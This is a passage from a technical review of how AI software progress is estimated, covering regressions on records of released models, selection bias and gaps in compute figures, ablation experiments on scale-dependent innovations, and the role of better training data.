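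The opposite case, old knowledge on new hardware, is harder to test. Running an old program does not show what its programmers would have done with the new hardware. Grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of better hardware, but its programmers would surely have rewritten it if they had owned a 2019 server. Modern researchers cannot easily stand in for those programmers because they know too much. Even with a strict list of permitted techniques, they know which ones eventually worked and are worth months of effort. The students whom AI Impacts suggested would know fewer techniques, but they also grew up knowing that large neural networks succeed. Experiments that train LSTMs, an older kind of language network, with more compute come closest, but modern researchers still choose the settings.

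Data poses a similar dilemma. Researchers in the 1980s lacked today's large collections of text and images, many of which exist only because computers and the internet spread. If the re-enactment uses modern data, old methods get credit for a later improvement. If it uses only data from the period, a powerful machine may have too little to learn from, which would make hardware look less useful than it was.

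New software can also contain the results of computation done on later hardware. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if producing them took more compute than people could have afforded at the time. Endgame tables are worth only about 50 Elo points, but learned judgement can be worth far more. Stockfish has used a small neural network by default since version 12, so Hippke's comparison with Rebel includes the benefit of training it. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, the Go program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, because its network was trained in advance. Distillation, in which one language model is trained to imitate another, raises the same problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT for 3 per cent of its training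 compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed as a model to imitate.

Even swapping finished programs is becoming harder as old software is lost or stops working with modern systems. Fichte and colleagues could not find the source code of siege, whose author had retired, and could not get BerkMin, another successful solver of that period, to run on a modern system. Hippke and Christiano wanted to test a 1990s version of the chess program Fritz, but versions from before 2001 do not support the interface that modern testing programs use. Hippke chose Rebel because its author had converted it to work with that interface.

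## Statistical estimates from records of AI models

Most recent estimates of software progress come from records of AI models. Researchers have a release date, some measure of performance and at least a rough figure for training compute for several hundred language models. They can use these to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen, without rewriting old programs or finding old machines. One method picks a level of performance and fits a trend line to the compute that successive models needed to reach it. The other fits one formula to all the models, treating compute and time as separate causes of better performance.

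### Drawing a line at a fixed level

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the line method as a secondary check on their main estimate. They looked for models that predicted text about as well as three well-known ones. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, a 4.1× reduction per year. The rate was 3.3× per year for Gopher, a larger model from 2021, and only 1.7× for Megatron-LM. Yet GPT-2 and Megatron-LM predicted text about equally well. Most of the difference between their rates is probably noise, because each line is based on only a handful of models.

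With few models, the method can also produce absurd results. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction in compute every month would compound to a reduction of more than 200 million-fold in a year.

The choice of performance level affects the estimate even when data are plentiful. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) raised this problem with the earlier finding that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019. Early methods can reach an easy target with a modest increase in compute, so newer methods appear to save little. They may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes software appear to explain almost all of the progress. The estimated pace of software progress can differ about tenfold as a result.

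Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to about a hundred image-recognition models, with separate terms for compute, data and better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.4 to 8. In a summary for Epoch AI, they attributed about 45 per cent of the progress to more compute, 45 per cent to better algorithms and 10 per cent to more data. More than three quarters of the algorithmic progress came from using compute more efficiently, and the rest came from using data more efficiently.

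A formula of this kind gives the same rate for every target, so researchers do not have to choose a target, but it does not show that the true rate does not vary between targets. If newer methods save more at some scales than at others, the fitted rate is an average over the scales in the record.

### A scaling law with a time trend

For language, Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured their error in predicting two standard collections of text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for the size of the network and the amount of training text:

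L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

Here L and E are again the error and its floor, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The term A / Nᵃ is the error that remains because the network is too small, and B / Dᵇ is the error that remains because it was trained on too little text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these errors shrink.

Software progress enters as a multiplier on N and D that grows every year:

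L = E + A / (N × e^(p × t))ᵃ + B / (D × e^(q × t))ᵇ

where t is the number of years since a reference date. A network trained t years later behaves as if it had e^(p × t) times as many parameters and e^(q × t) times as much text. The regression measures how much a year reduces each kind of error and how much extra size or text reduces it. Dividing the effect of a year by the effect of scale gives p and q.

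| | Effect of one year | Effect of scale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.004 | 0.068 | p = 0.06 |
| Data | 0.036 | 0.040 | q = 0.90 |
| Compute | | | p + q = 0.96 |

The two rates add because training compute is approximately 6 × N × D. At the combined rate of 0.96 a year, software multiplies effective compute by e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data and found a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to growth in effective compute of 1.8× to 6.3× a year, which matches the 2× to 6× in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

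The figure of 3× fits the later conference version of the work slightly better. There Ho and colleagues give a halving time of 6.1 months for their preferred formula and 7.5 months, or 3.0× a year, when they pool the results of many formulas. Their headline estimate is still about eight months, but with a much wider 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year.

The record is not precise enough to show that almost all the progress came from getting more out of each token of text, as the table implies if taken literally. Neither yearly effect is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, and in the resampled fits one tends to be high when the other is low. Only their combined effect on compute is reasonably stable. The formula also cannot separate better text from better use of the same text.

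Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest. The version they chose explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the left-out results. But versions in which the exponents change over time did almost as well, so the record can't rule out improvements whose benefit grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later found such improvements in training experiments.

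If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, software multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 while training compute grew about a million-fold. Software would then account for 42 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues caution that they never observed a saving of even 10,000-fold between two actual models. They also used Shapley's rule to divide the fall in error among its causes, and attributed between 5 and 40 per cent of it to software, depending on which models they compared.

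The same study estimated that the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all large language models now use, was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The 95 per cent interval runs from 3.3 to 46. The record is too sparse to show when any change in the overall pace occurred. Progress looks much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference mostly disappears if the dividing date is moved by a year.

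### A common scale for capability

Text-prediction error is convenient for a long record, but people use language models to answer questions and write programs. Benchmarks for these abilities rarely last long enough to show a trend, since the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their formula is

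expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

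The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and no information about compute or dates. The estimates were 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the estimate for the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The capability scale predicts most scores fairly well, and it agrees closely with an independent measure from METR, which evaluates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. But a single number cannot describe everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models score higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

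To get from capability to software progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + software quality

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, and software quality among the most capable models rose by 0.297 a year. Software progress is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6× a year.

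Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which measures how much capability compute adds. The first two Llama families give k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply software progress of 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12, which implies 20× a year. The estimate is higher when k is lower because, if compute adds less capability, it takes a larger multiplier on compute to explain the observed gains. Across the three families, the 95 per cent intervals range from 1× to 50× a year.

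The share of progress due to software is much less uncertain than the multiplier. At the three values of k, software quality rose by between 0.26 and 0.40 units a year, which is roughly half to three quarters of the total gain of 0.55. Forecasters can use these figures directly to estimate how much capability would improve with training compute held fixed, but they need the multiplier to estimate how much compute a dangerous capability will require in five years.

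### Catching up and moving ahead

The compute needed to match an older model's capabilities can fall faster than software improves the best new models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, measures that fall in compute, or "catch-up" progress. Frontier progress is the software gain available to a laboratory trying to build a model more capable than any existing one.

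Scher applied the line method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and a capability index from the company Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. The median slope across the levels was 16× a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of the levels was 60×. Overall, he expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

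Catch-up can be faster partly because distillation makes small models cheap to train, though it does not help a developer whose largest model is already the best in the world. Developers who repeat an achievement also know that it is possible and have a clear target to optimise for.

In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI and put software progress at around 10× a year, including gains from later stages of training. He gave an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50× and said his answer could change from day to day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a lower central estimate of 2.5×. It pools four estimates, based on language models, image recognition, prices and training experiments, and in principle gives the most weight to the efficiency of running models, because that determines how much research AI systems could do.

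| Source | What it covers | Software progress a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with the best software | 9× | 3× to 40× (across model families) |
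| Scher | Catch-up, median level | 16× | None given |
| Scher | Catch-up, weighted average | 60× | None given |
| Scher | Expected catch-up in the next year | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× (range used) |

Some of these intervals describe statistical error within one formula, while the 80 per cent intervals are personal judgements that allow for the formula being wrong. The estimates share authors, compute figures and many AI models, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the nine rows were independent.

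The highest rates also cannot be extrapolated far. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3× to 60× a year. After three years at 60×, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than 1/600 of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. A rate of 60× may describe how quickly developers caught up with particular models over a year or two, but it is very hard to believe as a long-term trend.

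### Shared progress and individual developers

All of these methods treat software as something that improves steadily for everyone, although some laboratories are clearly better at training models than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the improvements that all developers share from those that belong to one company. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The regression is

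ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Using ten times the compute raises the transformed score by 0.789. The period term measures progress common to all developers, and the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage. The model term covers everything else, including lucky choices, specialisation and errors in the data.

At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). A tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a score increase of 0.789, so shared progress was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the yearly rate is 7.5^(12 / 19.5), or 3.5×.

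This result supports the older 3× estimate less strongly than it appears to. In the regression, the whole gain comes between the first period and the middle one, which would mean that software stopped improving in 2024, and that is hard to believe. The rate also depends on the sample. For the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives 1.6× a year, and the period effect behind it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the half of those models with the most compute, it gives about 11× a year, mainly because the estimated effect of compute is much smaller.

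Nvidia and Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and the model term explained 47 per cent.

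At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. They reach the opposite conclusion for small models that match an old score. The table shows both comparisons, in units of the transformed score.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
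| Shared software progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared software contributes the same amount in both columns. In the first, estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold, far more than the 7.5-fold software gain. In the second, the score barely changed while compute fell 50-fold, so something other than compute must account for the whole saving, as in any comparison that holds performance fixed.

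The second column also shows that catch-up can be faster than shared progress. Picking the smallest model that reaches a score also picks the most efficient developer. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the saving came from switching from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron, and the other half came from progress that all developers shared. Including small developers raises the measured saving from 50-fold to 8,000-fold.

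The frontier result depends heavily on where the comparison starts. Llama 2 70B is the best model in the first period of this dataset, but OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. A 5,000-fold increase in about a year and a half is far faster than the usual estimate of 5× a year for frontier training compute. At 5× a year, compute would have grown about 14-fold between the midpoints of the first and last periods. It would then account for 56 per cent of the combined growth from compute and shared software, which is still the larger share but by a much smaller margin.

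### When software and compute go together

If models from the same year differ so much in software, a formula that uses only the year to account for software can wrongly attribute those differences to compute. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) works out how this affects the estimate of Ho and colleagues. Laboratories test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train, so the size of the training run probably depends on the quality of the software.

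As with firms and their inputs, the dependence could be positive or negative. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimate of software progress is too low. But a company with better methods may be able to release the leading model after a modest training run, while a rival needs a bigger run to make up for worse methods. In that case the estimate is too high.

Whitfill's proof treats the amount of training data as the only input, but the same algebra works for compute. It implies that

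measured rate = (g − s × d) / (1 + s)

where g is the true rate of software progress, d is the growth rate of compute, and both are logarithmic. The term s is the percentage by which software is better, among models of the same year, when compute is 1 per cent higher.

Suppose software really improves 3× a year and compute grows 5×. If s is 0.2, a model with twice the compute of another from the same year has software that is about 15 per cent more efficient. The regression would then estimate software progress at only 1.9× a year. If s is −0.2, the estimate would be 5.9×. Even a fairly weak link between compute and software can therefore change the estimate by a factor of three, and collecting data on more models of the same kind would not correct the error.

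In Whitfill's simulations, which used the dates and dataset sizes from the original record, a true rate of 45 per cent a year produced an estimate of 16.5 per cent when software and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. He warns that these numbers depend on how much he assumed software to vary.

He also suggests that the estimated rate of software progress may be too high. In experiments that train many models with the same methods, the exponent on data, b, is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.040. Since software progress equals the effect of a year divided by b, the rate could be too high by a factor of about nine. This factor applies to the logarithmic rate, so 3× a year would become about 1.1×, and the halving time would rise from eight months to six years. Ho, the lead author of the original estimate, called the objection "potentially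 quite a devastating rebuttal".

The factor of nine is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill describes it as a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested that about 80 per cent of their models with known compute fall in a range where scaling laws with very different exponents look alike. A rate of 1.1× a year also fits badly with the retraining of image-recognition networks, where people chose the target and counted the operations. At that rate, the compute needed to match AlexNet would have fallen by a factor of little more than two in seven years, but it fell by a factor of 44.

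A smaller upward bias seems likely, at least in recent data. In Ho's review, an ordinary regression on the *Rosetta Stone* data gives software progress of 20× a year, while the method based on Llama families gives 6×. Comparing models within a family largely avoids Whitfill's problem because the software is the same. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, though the result was not statistically significant. GPT-4.5, the largest model in their frontier comparison, was inefficient even for an OpenAI model.

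### Gaps in the compute figures

Distillation produces the same upward bias, because a small model's recorded compute leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. In a regression, small training runs then appear to use excellent software. Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped distilled models for this reason, but developers do not always disclose how they trained a model. They may also use a large model to write training text for a small one, as Microsoft did for its Phi models. Some of Microsoft's apparent 60-fold advantage may therefore come from other companies' compute.

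Later stages of training are another gap. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and, in recent models, to reason step by step. The 2024 estimate excludes these improvements, so it understates software progress, broadly defined. Newer estimates based on benchmark scores include at least part of the benefit, but developers publish very little about how much compute this training uses. If a laboratory uses a lot of compute for later training and the record omits it, the resulting gain looks like better software.

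The few available figures for later training suggest that it matters a lot. According to Ho's review, individual techniques have typically improved models as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would, and early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has informally estimated that later training improves by 3× a year, but has not explained how it reached that figure. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which training figures do not include, so Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models.

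For the most important closed models, even estimates of the compute used in the main training run are guesses. Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai because they knew of no other source. The figure they used for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out several months later. Compute still explained most of the progress at the frontier when these 16 models were excluded, but that comparison leaves out many of the models that define the frontier.

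Even random errors in the compute figures can make software progress look faster than it is. A model looks less efficient if its compute is overestimated and more efficient if it is underestimated, so high recorded compute goes with apparently poor software, which corresponds to a negative s in the formula above. If a tenth of the variation in recorded compute among models of the same year is error, true progress of 3× a year appears as about 4×. Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. If analysts overestimate the compute of the newest closed models in particular, they will underestimate software progress.

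Benchmark scores have a similar weakness, because developers can train for the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of difficult mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, or from 3.5× to 4.4× a year. The gap between efficient and inefficient models also widened, from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers concentrated on mathematics. Such gains are useful to anyone who needs mathematics done, but they overstate how much less compute a generally capable model needs. Ho thinks the estimates should be reduced only slightly for this reason, since models that improve on benchmarks usually improve at other tasks too, though he admits he can't say by how much.

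## Training experiments on the sources of efficiency gains

Records of released models cannot show which innovations made training more efficient, because developers usually change many things between one model and the next. Researchers who train their own networks can change one thing at a time. In an ablation, they replace one component of a modern design with its older equivalent, retrain the network, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same error. If the modern network needs 1.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the altered one needs 1.4 × 10¹⁵, the modern component's compute-equivalent gain is 1.4×.

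That gain may be different for a larger training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, therefore defines it as a function of compute, f(C), such that

the new method with C / f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C FLOP

If f(C) is 2 for every C, the new method halves the compute needed for a run of any size. If f(C) rises with C, tests on small networks understate the savings on large ones. The MIT team used this idea to look for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023.

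### Small gains from individual changes

The ablations used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to mark each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A newer formula inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
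| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| A different timetable for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05× |

To see whether such gains multiply, the MIT team built a "Retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. Multiplying the separate gains gives the modern design a 3.55× efficiency advantage, but the measured advantage was 1.33×. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Here the multiplied gains come to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The team explains that components work best with others of their own generation. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, so removing parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed.

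These two results show the same discrepancy, since the prediction for the LSTM includes the same 3.55× and both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7. The size of the discrepancy also depends on the method. Lines fitted to many training runs give a combined gain of 1.33×, whereas comparing individual runs, which is closer to how the ablations worked, gives 2.7×. By the second method, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain by only about 30 per cent.

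Either way, the total is far too small. The team took rough values from the literature for three improvements it did not test: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these raises the gain over the LSTM to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two gains that grow with scale

The team next trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family. The error above the floor was

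Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer has a larger exponent than the LSTM, so its error falls faster as compute grows. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an error of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at reaching 4.4. Extending the lines to the training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77×.

The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern model's, so the team treats the four newer components as equally useful at every scale. This is a reasonable approximation over the range it tested, but if the small difference in exponents is real, it would roughly double the components' combined gain over seven orders of magnitude.

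The other scale-dependent change concerns how to divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the network. Two years later, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that network and text should grow about equally. According to the formulas in the MIT paper, following Kaplan's rule with 10²² FLOP would mean training a network of about 41 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of text, while the best split would be about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

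The gain from correcting the mistake grows with scale. Under the same formulas, it is only 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.4× at 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. Kaplan's error therefore had little effect when he made it, but became significant as training runs grew. Its effect in practice is unclear, because nobody knows how many developers followed his rule.

The MIT team extended all of these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its estimate of the compute frontier in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360×.

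| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus make up 88 per cent of the total. The 3,360× gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× from the records, but it leaves out data and tokens. Including the rough values for both would raise it to about 17,000×. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP and gave a total of more than 20,000×, which some commentaries quote.

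### Measured progress without new inventions

If a method's advantage grows with scale, larger training runs alone can produce what looks like software progress. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Beyond that point, the error above the floor falls with training compute C as C^(−0.06) for the old method and as C^(−0.08) for the new one. If the new method uses c times 10¹⁵ FLOP, the old one needs c^(0.08/0.06) = c^(4/3) times 10¹⁵ FLOP to match it.

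| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 100× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000× |

If every laboratory adopted the new method, nobody invented anything else, and training compute grew 5× a year, the gain over the old method would grow by a factor of 5^(1/3), or about 1.7, each year. A researcher who used the old method as the reference would report steady software progress and credit it with a quarter of the growth in effective compute, while one who used the new method would report no software progress.

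Both measurements are correct. The growing advantage needed both the invention and the larger runs, but only the second researcher's answer shows what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the MIT team's extrapolation, mixture-of-experts Transformers improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs. They don't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because the team assumes a constant 2× advantage over them.

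Whether hardware or software contributes more also depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates that software's gain is only about 20×, less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law would bring. At the 2023 frontier, software's gain is about a hundred times as large as hardware's.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concluded that the eight-month halving time in the records is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter on his post questioned this, because the records contain many Transformers from different years, and a regression should show it if later ones were no better at the same compute. The objection is a good one, but the regression gives LSTMs and Transformers the same exponents. Compute and date also rise together in the data, so it is hard to distinguish an advantage that grows with compute from one that grows with time.

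### How far the extrapolation holds

The largest training runs in the MIT experiments used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM trend has to be extrapolated even further. If the Transformer is 1,300 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. That is about a hundred million times as much compute as any LSTM in the study used, and far more than anyone has used to train one.

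Small inaccuracies in the exponents matter a great deal over such a long extrapolation. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction and held the error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The finding that a few changes dominate is therefore more robust than the estimate of the total, although both assume that the lines stay straight. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho similarly noted that the degree of scale dependence may itself change with scale.

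The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. Settings can matter a lot. For example, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was part of the recommended recipe for LSTMs in 2017, but the LSTMs in this experiment had an error of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. Better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap. However, an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs.

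The MIT total includes a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which probably makes scale dependence look too small. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, though their estimates differ widely: 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total to nearly 12,000×.

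### A second set of experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues also tested whether gains depend on scale in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They sorted innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured how many training steps each modified version needed to reach the unmodified version's final error.

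| Innovation | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

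The last two methods reduce the computing resources needed for attention, the Transformer's comparison of tokens. They made the smaller network worse and left the larger one roughly unchanged, which Sanderson and colleagues took as support for their classification. However, the larger network's results are not quite consistent. With either method, it finished with a lower error than the ordinary version, which should mean a gain above 1 by the study's definition.

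More surprisingly, the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank as the network grew. Together, the three innovations gave a 3.48× gain in the smaller network but only 1.80× in one about twice the size. If that decline continued, they would soon help very little, so "compute-independent" describes them poorly, at least in this experiment. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The runs also stopped after 50,000 steps, while full training takes about 600,000, so innovations that mainly speed up early training would look better than they are.

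The combined gains were also close to the products of the individual gains (3.65× and 1.92×), unlike the MIT team's. So whether innovations overlap may depend on which ones researchers combine.

For the largest innovations, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published comparisons. The paper that introduced the Transformer reported matching or beating earlier translation systems with a twentieth to a fiftieth of the compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, guessed that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain. The team's own experiments cannot support a number like that, since neither of the compute-dependent methods they tested produced a gain.

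### Better data as a rival explanation

All of these experiments held the training text fixed. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that this leaves out the main cause of recent progress. His best example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. He says its design and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge thinks this is almost entirely because its developers used more data, much of it generated by other models, and targeted the mathematics, programming and factual questions that benchmarks test. He also points to the companies that supply laboratories with expert-written examples. Two of these companies had revenues of around $1 billion each.

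Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute each time. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained networks on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data increased efficiency 12.0× and better recipes increased it 3.7×, so data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

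The two factors multiply to 44×, but upgrading both together improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in all. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains overlap heavily when measured in compute. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 starting point, data gets 92 per cent of the credit when counted first and 52 per cent when counted second. Data contributes more in either order, but the margin is uncertain.

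The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored lower than those trained on the 2019 text, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They might have scored higher than the others on a programming test.

Some gains from better data may shrink at larger scales. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared raw web text with five filtered versions. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but once a network had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, the raw text worked better than every filtered version. Filters remove text (the strictest kept 2.1 per cent), so a long training run repeats the remaining text many times. Even documents with shuffled words eventually helped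 a large enough network.

The largest training runs are still far from this reversal because the supply of raw text is so big. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text could become the better choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute. But the benefit of filtering may shrink long before it disappears, and much of the data progress that Patel and Han measured came from better filtering. Their 12× figure may therefore overstate how much the same improvements help at the frontier.

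Filtering is only one way to improve data. Patel and Han did not test distillation or training on text written by other models or by paid experts. Ho considers distillation and model-written text the strongest part of Millidge's case, but notes that some statistical studies tried to exclude both and still found very fast progress. He also thinks data improvements explain recent history better than scale dependence does, because models got better over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

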